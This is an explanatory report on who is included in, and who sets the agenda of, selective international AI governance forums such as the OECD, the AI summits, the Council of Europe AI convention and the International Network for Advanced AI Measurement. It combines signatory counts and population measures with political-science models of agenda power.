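# Who Is Included and Who Sets the Agenda in Selective International AI Governance Forums

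## What plurilateral AI forums are and what openness means in them

Governments work out much of the international policy on artificial intelligence (AI) in forums that admit only some states. One is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and they agree among themselves on methods for testing advanced AI. In July 2026 they completed their first joint guidance for organisations that test AI systems. These systems are used far beyond the members' jurisdictions. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the July meeting by Britain's AI Security Institute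 (AISI), describes them as built and deployed "across borders, languages and industries". A health ministry in Brazil or Indonesia that wants to check an AI system before buying it can read the guidance, but its government is not a member of the Network.

The Network is a plurilateral forum, meaning an international body or process that has several member states and admits members by invitation, criteria or political alignment.

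### Two states, several states, all states

Plurilateral forums fall between bilateral forums, which have two states, and universal forums, in which every state may take part. They range from the G7, with seven governments, to bodies with several dozen members. An example of a bilateral arrangement is the April 2024 agreement between Britain and the United States to carry out at least one joint safety test of an AI model. The usual example of a universal forum is the UN General Assembly, which in 2024 adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared commitments on digital technology, including AI.

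Diplomats often call all of these except the bilateral ones "multilateral", and the academic definition allows it. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, adopts political scientist John Ruggie's classic definition of multilateralism as the coordination of relations among three or more states according to general principles of conduct. By that definition, the Network and the General Assembly are both multilateral. Natorski also cites scholars who reserve the word for inclusive dialogue and use "minilateralism" when a handful of states meet. The narrower terms are more useful for judging openness, because openness depends on the rule of admission rather than the number of participants. A forum that picks its members is still plurilateral if it has a hundred of them. If only thirty delegations attend a universal forum, it is still universal,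 because the others were free to come.

Admission rules differ considerably. Host governments have sent the invitations to the AI summits. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, admits only European states as members, but for its AI treaty it also let in states from other continents that shared its "values and aims". The G7 has no charter or application procedure. Its members are large, wealthy democracies that regard one another as partners.

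As a result, there are many forums, but Natorski observes that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant initiatives. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, warn that overlapping forums could draw political attention away from the summits. These are the main plurilateral forums, with the General Assembly added for comparison.

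| Forum | Founded | Kind of member | Kind of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy | 1961; work on AI since 2016 | Mostly high-income states; non-members may adhere to its AI principles | Statements of principle, policy guidance and data |
| Global Partnership on AI, an initiative to support responsible AI development, now hosted by the OECD | 2018, on the initiative of France and Canada | Governments, with experts from outside government | Expert reports and projects |
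| G7 Hiroshima Process, the G7's work on rules for developers of advanced AI | 2023 | The seven G7 governments and the European Union | Guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI |
| AI summits, a series that began at Bletchley Park in England | 2023 | Governments, companies and researchers whom the host invites | Declarations and voluntary company commitments |
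| Council of Europe, whose Committee on AI drafted a treaty between 2022 and 2024 | 1949 | 46 European states; some others joined the treaty talks | A treaty |
| The Network, which links public bodies that test AI | 2024 | Government-backed institutes and the European Union | Joint tests and technical guidance |
| UN General Assembly (universal) | 1945 | Every UN member state | Resolutions |

### Principles, declarations and treaties

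Depending on the instrument, a state that signs or endorses a text from one of these forums may take on a legal duty, a political promise or something weaker.

Statements of principle set out general aims that governments undertake to pursue in their own way. The model for AI is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains five principles, including transparency and accountability, and five recommendations for national policy. OECD Recommendations have no legal force. The OECD describes them as political commitments, with an expectation that adhering states "will do their best to implement them". OECD members could have adopted a Decision on AI, which would have legally bound every member that did not abstain from the vote, but they did not. Peer scrutiny holds states to the Recommendation, and a standing committee must report regularly on its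 implementation to the OECD's governing Council.

Such a text can have wide influence without legal force. In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted its AI principles, G20 leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from them. China and India, which belong to the G20 but not the OECD, thus supported ideas from a text that other governments had adopted. The same principles feed into the G7's Hiroshima Process, according to JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI regulation for lawyers.

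A summit declaration is the text that leaders or ministers issue at the end of a meeting. A recent example is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), from a meeting that French president Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. The full text is also in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories, which include companies as well as governments, commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations. But the text sets no deadline, names no body to check compliance, and has no procedure for ratification. Some of the promises are also weaker than the word "commit" suggests. On incident reports, for example, the signatories only recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation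 mechanism would help". A government that does nothing after signing breaks no treaty, though it may lose some credibility with the other signatories.

A declaration can read much like a statement of principle, and neither creates legal duties. In practice, they differ in who follows up after the meeting. The OECD has a committee and staff whose job is to do this, whereas follow-up on a declaration depends on what its host, or the host of the next meeting, chooses to do.

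A treaty is legally binding, but only on states that have completed the steps of consent. For example, negotiators finished drafting the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI in March 2024, the Committee of Ministers adopted it in May, and it opened for signature in September. By signing, a state expresses its intention to join and, under the general law of treaties, accepts little more than a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. It takes on the treaty's own duties by ratifying it, usually after a vote in parliament, or by accession, the equivalent step for a state that never signed. The treaty must also enter into force, which for this convention happens three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states.

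The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories by October 2026, of which only the European Union had ratified. The convention needs ratifications from three Council of Europe member states to enter into force, and it had none, because the Union is not a member state. The Council of Europe (2026) presents the convention as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind, but the convention did not yet bind any state. Governments had meanwhile been carrying out and reviewing the non-binding OECD Recommendation for years. Even once in force, the convention will not place identical duties on every party, because each can choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them, while Ukraine has declared that it will take "other appropriate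 measures".

The Network's guidance is technical advice and belongs to none of these types. It has an effect only where testers choose to follow it.

### Host, chair, sherpa, secretariat, observer, endorser

A forum's membership list leaves out most of what happens inside it. The people and governments in a meeting hold different roles, and some roles influence the result far more than others.

The host is the government that convenes a meeting. Hosts of the AI summits have had a great deal of power because the series has no founding document. Velasco and colleagues describe the series as an improvised sequence that relies heavily on each host's ability to organise a complex event quickly and secure commitments. They recommend that the previous, current and next hosts prepare the meetings together as a troika, so that priorities do not change completely with each new host.

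The chair gives delegates the floor, judges when they agree and often proposes compromise wording when they do not. The same government can be both host and chair, as in the G7, where one member holds the presidency each year. In a standing committee, the two roles are usually separate.

In the months before a summit, officials called sherpas negotiate on their leaders' behalf. They and their deputies settle most of the text before the leaders arrive, so a government invited only to the summit itself usually comes too late to change much.

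A secretariat is the staff that keeps a forum's records, circulates drafts and tracks what members promised at the last meeting. The OECD and the Council of Europe have permanent secretariats. The AI summits have had none, and Velasco and colleagues propose a small core team that would stay on from one host to the next. In the Network, one member does part of this work. Britain's AISI announced in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that, as Network Coordinator for 2026, it would lead the work of turning members' discussions into detailed guidance. This helps the other members, but it also puts AISI in charge of the draft.

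Observers attend without full membership, but their influence varies widely. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report on its AI convention, eleven non-European states, including the United States, took part in the negotiations as observers, as did 68 representatives of civil society and industry. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study from the Berlin think tank GPPi, names the United States, despite its observer status, and the European Commission as the two actors that dominated the discussions.

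An endorser publicly supports a finished text, but endorsement does not show that a government helped to write it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments as endorsers of the Paris Call on the day of the meeting, when the statement was still open to new endorsements. The Dutch copy, dated the next day, lists nine, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom added. Neither list shows which governments worked on the wording. The text itself also varies, since the French and Dutch copies name "verification" among the urgent priorities and the Canadian one does not. A government can also take part in discussions without endorsing the result. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions but the United States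 did not sign.

### Five kinds of openness

Because the roles differ so much, "Is this forum open?" has no single answer. Openness here means how far outsiders can do each of five things:

- Entry: whether a state or organisation outside the forum can get into its meetings, and who decides.
- Agenda: whether it can put a question up for discussion, or influence the order of items and the choice of the draft from which talks begin.
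- Drafting: whether it can propose and contest wording while the text is still changing.
- Information: whether it can see the drafts, minutes, evidence and test results that members see, and early enough to use them.
- Later joining: whether it can sign, adhere or accede once the text is final, and on what conditions.

The Council of Europe's convention shows how far these five can diverge in a single forum. Entry was fairly open for a European organisation, with states from four other continents in the talks. EU Monitor, a site that follows European legislation, notes that non-member states which took no part in the drafting may also accede later. Drafting was less open, at least to groups outside government. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy organisation that followed the negotiations, complained that non-member states had NGOs shut out of the drafting and set up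 a secretive procedure. CAIDP is an interested party, and the Council of Europe's own report stresses that it wanted to involve such groups closely. The two accounts are compatible if NGOs could sit in the committee but not in the smaller meetings where governments wrote the text. Averaging the five would hide this difference between entry and drafting, which is a good reason to judge each separately.

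Openness concerns outsiders. Concentration, a related property, is the degree to which influence inside a forum rests with a few states or companies that hold the seats, the drafting roles, the expertise or the information. The Network's American member, for example, hosted the December 2025 meeting at which the institutes reached a preliminary consensus on testing. NIST, the US standards agency to which that institute belongs, wrote afterwards that the consensus "reflects many of" the institute's own efforts. This is weak evidence of control, because an agency has reasons to talk up its influence to an audience at home, but it does suggest that the ten members can have equal seats and still have unequal influence on the result.

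Opinions differ on how open these forums should be. A small group may reach agreement faster, especially when its members have the relevant expertise and companies. But states outside the group still bear the risks, which the Paris signatories themselves called "inherently global", and the group may later need those states to apply what it has agreed.

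## How to count who is included

Entry is the easiest of the five kinds of openness to measure, because most forums publish a list of members or signatories. The best-known count for AI is in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts who served in a personal capacity. The group checked all 193 UN member states against seven AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven states were party to all of the initiatives, and 118 were party to none.

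### The UN advisory body's count

The initiatives were the OECD's AI principles, the G20's AI principles, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a 2022 ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the first two AI summits, at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Nearly all the absent states come from three of the UN's five regional groups.

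| UN regional group | States party to none | States in the group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 | 54 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 54 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 33 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 23 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 0 | 29 | 0% |

The seven states that were party to all seven initiatives are the members of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States). One of the sampled texts was a statement by G7 ministers, so no other state could have been party to all seven. The figure of seven states is therefore partly a result of the sample, and is poor evidence of how exclusive the other six initiatives were.

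The full distribution is a better guide to concentration. If each state's participation in one initiative counts as a place, multiplying each group of states by the number of initiatives it was party to gives (7 × 7) + (2 × 6) + (5 × 5) + (7 × 4) + (10 × 3) + (23 × 2) + (21 × 1) = 211 places. The 21 states that were party to four or more initiatives, about a ninth of the UN's members, held 114 of these places, or 54%.

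These results depend on four counting rules.

- A state was a party if it had endorsed the text. Draft slides on the same count, which UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, has published, use the word "co-signing". The Council of Europe entry is an exception, because it is a drafting group rather than a text, and there the test was presumably taking part in the talks. All 46 Council of Europe members could do so, which helps to explain why almost no European state scored zero.
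- Regional initiatives did not count. A state whose only work on AI took place in the African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations scored zero.
- UN instruments did not count either. The advisory body left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024.
- Membership of the European Union or the African Union was not enough by itself to make a state a party.

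Readers often miss the rule on UN instruments. For example, *The Global Majority AI Agenda* (Stewart Gloster and Bawa 2024) reproduces the advisory body's chart and then says that "118 UN member states have yet to participate in global AI governance". That is wrong, because all 118 could take part in the General Assembly's resolutions. The chart shows only that they were absent from seven selected initiatives outside the UN.

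The rule on regional unions matters mostly for Africa. It did not affect the European Union's members, which all belong to the Council of Europe and so had access to its drafting group. The African Union joined the G20 in 2023, four years after the G20 adopted its AI principles. If the advisory body had credited African states with those principles anyway, all 48 African states among the 118 would have counted as involved, and the total would have fallen to 70. The stricter rule is reasonable for counting countries that speak for themselves, since a single African Union delegation cannot argue for dozens of different national positions, but it understates how many governments have some way to take part.

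The same report also recommends a new UN policy dialogue and an AI office in the UN Secretariat, and a high count of excluded states strengthens the advisory body's case for both. But the totals are consistent (the regional figures add up to 118 and the distribution to 193), and the report concedes that selectivity is understandable while governance is at an early stage. According to UNCTAD's slides, only nine of the 118 were among the top 60 AI nations, which helps the case for small forums. So most of the absent states had little AI industry of their own to regulate, though their citizens use systems built elsewhere.

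### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Several new texts have appeared since the advisory body reported, and their lists of signatories change quickly. One is an appeal for mandatory testing and stronger oversight of frontier AI, which Norway and Finland launched in September 2026. On 21 September, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) listed leaders from 20 states and the president of the European Commission. The next day, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries. Another state may have joined overnight, or the higher figure may be a count of national leaders, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed, making 21 leaders from 20 states. By 20 November the total was 32, according to *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a UN News report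 in Global Issues.

The table gives each count with its date. The figures for the Paris and Delhi summit statements are rounded from press reports at the time and include international organisations as well as states, so the shares for those two are slightly too high.

| Text or body | Date of count | States | Share of 193 | Other signatories or members | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris AI Action Summit statement | February 2025 | About 60, with organisations | About 30% | Included in the total | Press reports |
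| Delhi AI Impact Summit declaration | February 2026 | Nearly 90, with organisations | About 45% | Included in the total | Press reports |
| The Network | July 2026 | 9 | 4.7% | European Union | AISI |
| Call for Control | 21 September 2026 | 20 | 10.4% | European Commission | President of the Republic of Finland |
| Call for Control | 20 November 2026 | 32 | 16.6% | European Commission | Global Issues |
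| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | 6 | 3.1% | 10 companies, 4 civil society groups | Prime Minister of Canada |
| Paris Call | 10 November 2026 | 9 | 4.7% | 9 companies | Government of the Netherlands |
| Paris Call | 20 November 2026 | 17 | 8.8% | 10 AI developers | Global Issues |

A count of the Paris Call's signatories could thus be off by a factor of nearly three, depending on the day. The date printed on a text may not match the date of its list. The Dutch copy gives 9 November as the day all nine governments signed, but the Canadian list from that day has six. The copies also differ on companies. The Japanese developer Sakana AI is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one.

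The Network again raises the question of how to count regional unions. It has nine member states if France counts and the European Union's other members do not. If all 27 EU states count, it covers 35 states, or 18% of the UN's membership. Germany and Italy are hard to classify because the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which preceded the Network, names both, but neither is a separate member of the Network. The advisory body's rule would count them as absent, which seems too harsh for two large states that help to set the Union's position.

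Totals like these cannot be added together because the same governments sign several texts. But the advisory body's method of looking for overlap can be applied to the latest lists that give names for the Network, the Call for Control and the Paris Call. Twenty-six states were on at least one of the three lists, and 167 were on none. Only Canada was on all three. Three of the 26 states were in Africa (Kenya, Sierra Leone and South Africa), and none were in Latin America and the Caribbean.

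The lists that name the states are older than the latest totals. Twelve more states had joined the Call for Control by 20 November, and eight more had joined the Paris Call. Even if none of these 20 were already on any of the three lists, 147 states would still be on none of them. This is not evidence that AI governance has become narrower since 2024, when the advisory body's figure was 118, because that figure came from a sample of seven initiatives and this one covers only three. This one also leaves out the Delhi declaration, which has far more endorsements than any of the three.

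### States, people and developers

Counting states gives Iceland the same weight as India, as voting in the UN General Assembly does. Other defensible measures of inclusion can give very different answers for the same meeting. The Bletchley summit of November 2023 is an example. The UK government published a list of the countries represented there, and Computer Weekly printed the signatories of the declaration, which were 28 states and the European Union.

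To calculate a forum's share of states, divide the number of states it includes by 193, the number of UN members. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* press release uses the same denominator. A forum with 28 states includes 14.5% of UN members (28 ÷ 193).

The 28 states had about 61% of the world's population in 2023, or 4.91 billion of 8.09 billion people, according to rounded UN estimates. India had 1.44 billion people, China 1.42 billion, the United States 0.34 billion, Indonesia 0.28 billion, Nigeria 0.23 billion and Brazil 0.21 billion. The other 22 states had about 0.99 billion between them.

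Another measure is the share of leading AI developers' home countries that a forum includes. No official list of leading developers exists, so anyone using this measure has to choose and publish one. A short current list would include the United States (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI), China (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI) and France (Mistral AI). All three governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, so the share on that list is 100%.

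So Bletchley included about a seventh of the world's states, three-fifths of its people and every country on the developer list. A critic and a defender of the summit could each cite a correct figure. The figures below apply the same calculation to three later texts, using 2023 populations throughout so that only the signatories vary.

| Text | Share of states | Share of population | Developers' home countries |
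|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 of 193 (14.5%) | 4.91 billion (61%) | 3 of 3 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 of 193 (14.0%) | 3.41 billion (42%) | 2 of 3 |
| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | 20 of 193 (10.4%) | 0.49 billion (6%) | 0 of 3 |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | 6 of 193 (3.1%) | 0.14 billion (2%) | 1 of 3 |

Between Bletchley and Seoul, the share of the world's states that signed hardly changed, but the signatories' share of the world's population fell by 19 percentage points. Mexico and New Zealand joined the list and Brazil, China and Ireland dropped off, according to the UK government's announcement of the Seoul statement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. China's absence caused most of the fall and is the most important difference between the two lists, but it doesn't show up in a count of countries.

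Measuring by population also has a weakness, because China and India dominate the total. Without them, Bletchley's share would drop from 61% to 25%. A forum could add fifty small states and barely change its share.

The developer measure is the most fragile because it depends on a short list of countries. Removing France, on the grounds that Mistral's models trail the American and Chinese leaders, lowers the Paris Call's share from one in three to zero. Adding Canada, where Cohere is based, raises the Call for Control's share from zero to one in four. The measure also leaves out companies that sign for themselves, such as Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which signed the Paris Call although the American government did not.

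The right measure depends on the claim being tested. If a forum's supporters say it speaks for the international community, the obvious check is the share of states it includes, along with the share of population. If they say its rules will change how companies build frontier AI, the developer measure matters more, and the Call for Control looks much weaker by that measure than by its count of 32 states.

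### What the lists leave out

All of these measures count a signatory as included, even if it had no part in the drafting. Six of the advisory body's seven entries have this limitation, since a state that endorsed a finished declaration was counted the same as one that wrote it. Identifying who chose the questions and the first draft requires separate evidence.

Signature lists also don't record how many people each government sent. A large delegation can cover parallel sessions, consult lawyers overnight and keep someone in the corridor where delegates negotiate wording, while a lone official has to choose among these. Travel costs and visas also limit participation. The host issues both the invitations and the visas, and the published record doesn't show which delegates missed the meeting because their visas arrived too late.

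Lack of interest does not seem to explain the short lists. Global Issues reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. But speaking about AI in New York takes much less work than following a technical negotiation for a year, and many governments have few specialists to spare. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in the same report that many countries lack the capacity to test AI models developed elsewhere. He cited World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. Because those teams handle emergencies such as cybersecurity breaches, the figures only indirectly indicate how many experts a government could send to a meeting.

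Some organisers have tried to make attendance easier. Barbados and the UN planned their AI safety summit in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026 as a hybrid meeting for about 150 participants, with a roundtable on access, inclusion and linguistic diversity. Remote participants do not need airfare or a visa, but they still have to work around time zones and they miss the informal conversations between sessions.

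*Pathways to Inclusion* (Gálvez Callirgos, 2025) provides some direct evidence about groups outside government. It surveyed 85 civil society organisations, including universities and professional associations, and supplemented the survey with online focus groups and interviews. Most of the organisations were in Africa, and nearly all the others were in Latin America and the Caribbean or in South and Southeast Asia. Far more had worked on AI governance through academic partnerships (42, or 49%) than had taken part in international negotiations (8, or 9%) or in setting technical standards (12, or 14%).

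The three main barriers in the study were lack of money, lack of technical expertise and not knowing about opportunities to take part. A forum can easily overlook the last barrier, since a secretariat can open a consultation to the whole world and still hear mostly from groups that already follow its website. Language makes this worse because, as Gálvez Callirgos points out, much of the debate takes place in English. The study's recommendations include interpretation, travel funding, multilingual calls for participants and consultations scheduled across time zones.

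Globethics, the Geneva-based ethics organisation that published the study, found respondents through its own regional centres and networks rather than by random sampling. Nearly half of the respondents had more than 50 staff, so small community groups probably take part in negotiations even less often than the 9% figure suggests. The survey also had no comparison group in Europe or North America, so it cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from being in a poorer region and how much any civil society organisation would face. Region may matter, since at least three of the four civil society signatories on the Paris Call's first list are based in Paris or Montreal.

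## How to find out who sets the agenda

Lists of members and signatories come from the end of a process. Agenda-setting happens earlier, when participants choose the questions, their order and the draft from which talks begin, and it leaves different records. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) argues that inclusion should mean a significant role in originating an agreement, not just an invitation to sign what others have drafted. Checking whether a state had such a role requires piecing together evidence, much of it from public documents.

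### Six questions to ask of any forum

The procedure covers a meeting from the first call to the follow-up. The researcher notes whether each answer comes from a document, a participant's account or an inference.

| Question | Records that may answer it | If there are none |
|---|---|---|
| Who called the meeting? | A mandate or resolution; the host's first announcement | Assume it was the government that announced the date and place |
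| Who chose the invitees? | Membership rules; invitation letters; participant lists | Assume the host chose, but do not guess at its reasons |
| Who wrote the first draft? | The draft's title page; covering notes; minutes | Treat the host or secretariat as the likely author until a participant confirms it |
| Who could amend it? | Rules of procedure; the drafting group's membership; successive drafts | Leave the answer open if only the final text is public |
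| Who could keep an item off? | Rules for proposing items; draft and final agendas; written requests | Infer nothing from silence alone; look for a request that the forum did not take up |
| Who followed up? | Progress reports; the next meeting's agenda | If the next meeting passes without a report, assume that nobody had the job |

The treaty talks held by the Council of Europe's committee on AI are a convenient example because the committee kept unusually good records. Its mandate is described in Digital Policy Alert's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in an online tracker of digital regulation. On 30 June 2022, the Committee of Ministers, where the member governments sit, asked the AI committee to draft a binding instrument. Much of the rest is in the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023), the secretariat's minutes of a three-day session that January.

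The committee had decided the previous September that only potential parties to the treaty would sit in its drafting group. Several civil society observers then wrote to the chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, asking to join the group or at least to watch. Delegations from four member states supported closer observation. The committee kept its rule but let all participants send proposed wording to the full meetings before and after each drafting session.

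The minutes also show how one draft became the starting point. Because the revised text had been ready for only a week, Schneider asked whether it, and in particular its order of chapters, could serve as the basis for later talks, and did not ask for comments on its substance. Delegations agreed, reserved their positions on the content, and settled the order in which they would discuss the chapters. After that, anyone who wanted a differently organised treaty had to argue against a text that delegations had already accepted as the basis for talks.

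These minutes don't show who wanted the drafting group closed. Natorski, citing a journalist's report, attributes this to the United States, which did not want to disclose states' positions publicly. Official minutes often record a decision without the pressure behind it, so a second source is valuable, such as an interview or an unofficial account like *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2022), which covers the September session. Natorski relied on an anonymous diplomat for the origins of a text from REAIM, a series of summits on military AI. The diplomat said the Netherlands prepared and negotiated the text before the 2023 summit in The Hague began. Readers cannot check a source like that, but without it they would not know who wrote the first draft.

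The committee adopted its agenda without changes in January 2023 and again at a Council of Europe session shortly before the talks ended. This is weak evidence that everyone was content with the agenda, because the minutes would look the same if the chair had already turned down a delegation's item in private.

How much to read into missing records depends on the forum. Velasco and colleagues warn that record-keeping can be irregular when a host organises a summit with few permanent staff. If a summit's drafts are unpublished, the host may be secretive, or the organising team may have moved on to other work. Missing records are more suspicious in a body that has a permanent secretariat and normally publishes its minutes.

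### Keeping items off, adding them and ordering them

Of the six questions, who could keep an item off the agenda is the hardest to answer, because a successful attempt leaves so little evidence. The classic treatment is *Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962). American sociologists who studied local politics kept finding that a few people held most of the power, while political scientists kept finding that it was widely spread. Bachrach and Baratz thought that both groups had missed something, and that researchers who count who wins each decision overlook the issues that never reach one. One of their examples is a professor who resolves to attack an old policy at the next faculty meeting and then sits through it in silence. A study of the faculty's votes would show no conflict.

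Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz used the term "nondecision-making" for the practice of using a community's values, institutions and procedures to limit decisions to "safe" issues. In an AI forum, for example, a government might want to discuss who gets access to advanced chips but never propose the topic because it expects the host to refuse.

A delegation that never asks about chips may also just not care about them. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept of nondecisions fails to separate covert control from a more general bias in how a community works. This is a serious problem for anyone tracing an agenda. A delegation may have kept quiet because a host's official warned it off, which would be control by someone who can be named, or because it took for granted that a safety summit was the wrong place for its question.

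Evidence that someone wanted an issue discussed helps to narrow this down. If a government raised a question at the UN in September and the question is missing from a forum's agenda in November, the omission needs explaining. A written request, or an item that disappears between two draft agendas, is stronger evidence.

Chairs have more visible ways to influence an agenda. Tallberg (2003), in *The Agenda-Shaping Powers of the EU Council Presidency*, studied the office that chairs most meetings of EU ministers and passes to a different member state every six months. He disagreed with the many scholars who thought the office brought responsibility without power, and described how a presidency can put new issues on the agenda, give more or less emphasis to issues already there, and keep issues off. He called only the first of these "agenda-setting", a narrower use of the term than the one here.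 His examples came mostly from the six presidencies between 1999 and 2001, and they are better evidence that a presidency can influence an agenda than of how often it does.

*The scheduling power of the EU Council Presidency* (Häge 2017) uses meeting time to study the presidency's influence on the Council's agenda. Häge recorded how long the Council's working parties, the groups of officials who go through proposals in detail, met between 1995 and 2014, and calculated each policy area's monthly share of the total. In almost every area, a considerable part of the variation in these shares coincided with changes of presidency. Häge had no measure of what each presidency wanted, so the result does not establish that attention shifted towards the new chair's priorities. The earlier research that Häge reviews is mixed. One study found that the presidency made no difference to the agenda of EU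 leaders' meetings, while another linked governments' interest in the environment to the number of environmental decisions under their presidencies.

Agenda-setting power is fairly hard to detect in the EU, because any member state can request an item and a blocked item need wait only six months for the next presidency. A summit host that writes the agenda and the guest list faces fewer limits, so its influence is probably greater, although nobody has measured it in the same way. Where a forum publishes its timetables, counting the hours given to each subject would be an easy first step.

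An earlier paper, *The Power of the Chair in International Bargaining* (Tallberg 2002), explains why governments give a chair such advantages. Negotiators hide what they would accept because they fear others will exploit it, so they can miss a deal that would suit everyone. A chair who hears each side's limits in confidence can find that deal, but can also use this knowledge to choose, among the possible deals, the one closest to their own government's wishes. Other members expect neutrality and may retaliate against a chair who is too partisan, but they also expect results, and a chair can often defend a biased compromise as the only one available.

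### The power of the proposer

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much influence comes from writing the only proposal, using local spending votes such as those on school budgets in Oregon. A committee or public agency proposes a budget, and residents vote yes or no. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set by law, which may be zero. Residents cannot propose a different figure, so the agency can ask for more than most of them would like, as long as a majority still prefers its budget to the fallback, and it can ask for more when the fallback is worse.

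The same reasoning applies to a declaration. Suppose declarations fall on a scale from 0 (access and development) to 10 (frontier risk). The status quo, which continues if there is no new text, is at 2. The host wants 9 and the only other member wants 4. Each government prefers texts closer to its own position. These numbers are hypothetical.

The other member wants 4 and the status quo is 2, so it will accept any text from 2 to 6. The host proposes 6 and gets it. A text at 6 is no better for the other member than no text. Romer and Rosenthal assume that people vote yes when indifferent, but if the member needed a reason to accept, the host could offer 5.9. More generally, a member that wants *m*, when the status quo *q* is lower, accepts anything from *q* to 2*m* − *q*, and the host picks the point in that range closest to its own aim.

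Another member that wants 2.5 would accept only texts from 2 to 3, so if the forum requires consensus, the host gets 3. This fits Tallberg's expectation that unanimity produces lowest-common-denominator agreements.

If the three members can instead propose amendments and decide by majority, the result is 4. The members that want 4 and 2.5 both prefer 4 to any higher text, and the host and the member that wants 4 both prefer it to any lower one. Majority voting without amendments would not produce this result, because the host would need only one other vote and could get it by proposing 6.

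Finally, suppose the newcomer is allowed to decline to sign. The host no longer needs its consent, so the text returns to 6, with one fewer signature than under consensus. The table shows how far each result is from what each government wants.

| Rule | Text | Host (wants 9) | First member (wants 4) | Newcomer (wants 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 2 | 7 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Two members, consensus | 6 | 3 | 2 | Not in the forum |
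| Three members, consensus | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Three members, majority, no amendments | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Three members, majority, amendments | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Three members, newcomer may not sign | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |

Giving the newcomer a seat changes the text only if the newcomer can also block or amend it. The first member does better when the newcomer has a veto, because the host then has to propose something closer to 4. A moderate government may therefore have a reason to invite a more sceptical one. The newcomer does better with a veto than with the right to propose amendments that the other two can outvote.

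### Where the assumptions break down

The single scale is the least realistic part of the model. A declaration can contain strong commitments on both frontier risk and access, or weak ones on both. Choosing the scale is also a way to exercise power. A position between 0 and 10 can't show whether the host kept chip exports off the agenda.

Having several issues to decide can also strengthen the proposer. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies an agenda setter who makes a series of proposals, each put against the winner of the last vote. It proves that when the range of possible policies is rich enough, as it is with several issues or a sum of money to divide, the setter gets its favourite outcome, whatever the starting point and even if voters look ahead. This is worrying for forums that vote, but it matters much less under consensus, where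 a member can reject every proposal and keep the status quo.

The model also assumes that the host knows what the others want. Suppose the first member is still the only other one, and the host can't tell whether it wants 4 or 3. A text at 4 would pass in either case, while a text at 6 would pass only if the member wants 4. If the host tries to minimise its average distance from 9, it should propose 6 only when it thinks that text is more likely than not to pass. The member therefore has a reason to sound less enthusiastic than it is. A chair who has heard the member's limits in confidence has less need to take that risk.

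*Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024) analyses a similar choice between a safe and a risky offer when the proposer can try again after a rejection. It finds cases in which agenda setters keep their power even though voters can hold out for a better offer. These are exceptions to the Coase conjecture, the idea that a monopolist loses its power when buyers can wait for a lower price. Summits also leave little time for holding out, since leaders expect a text before they leave.

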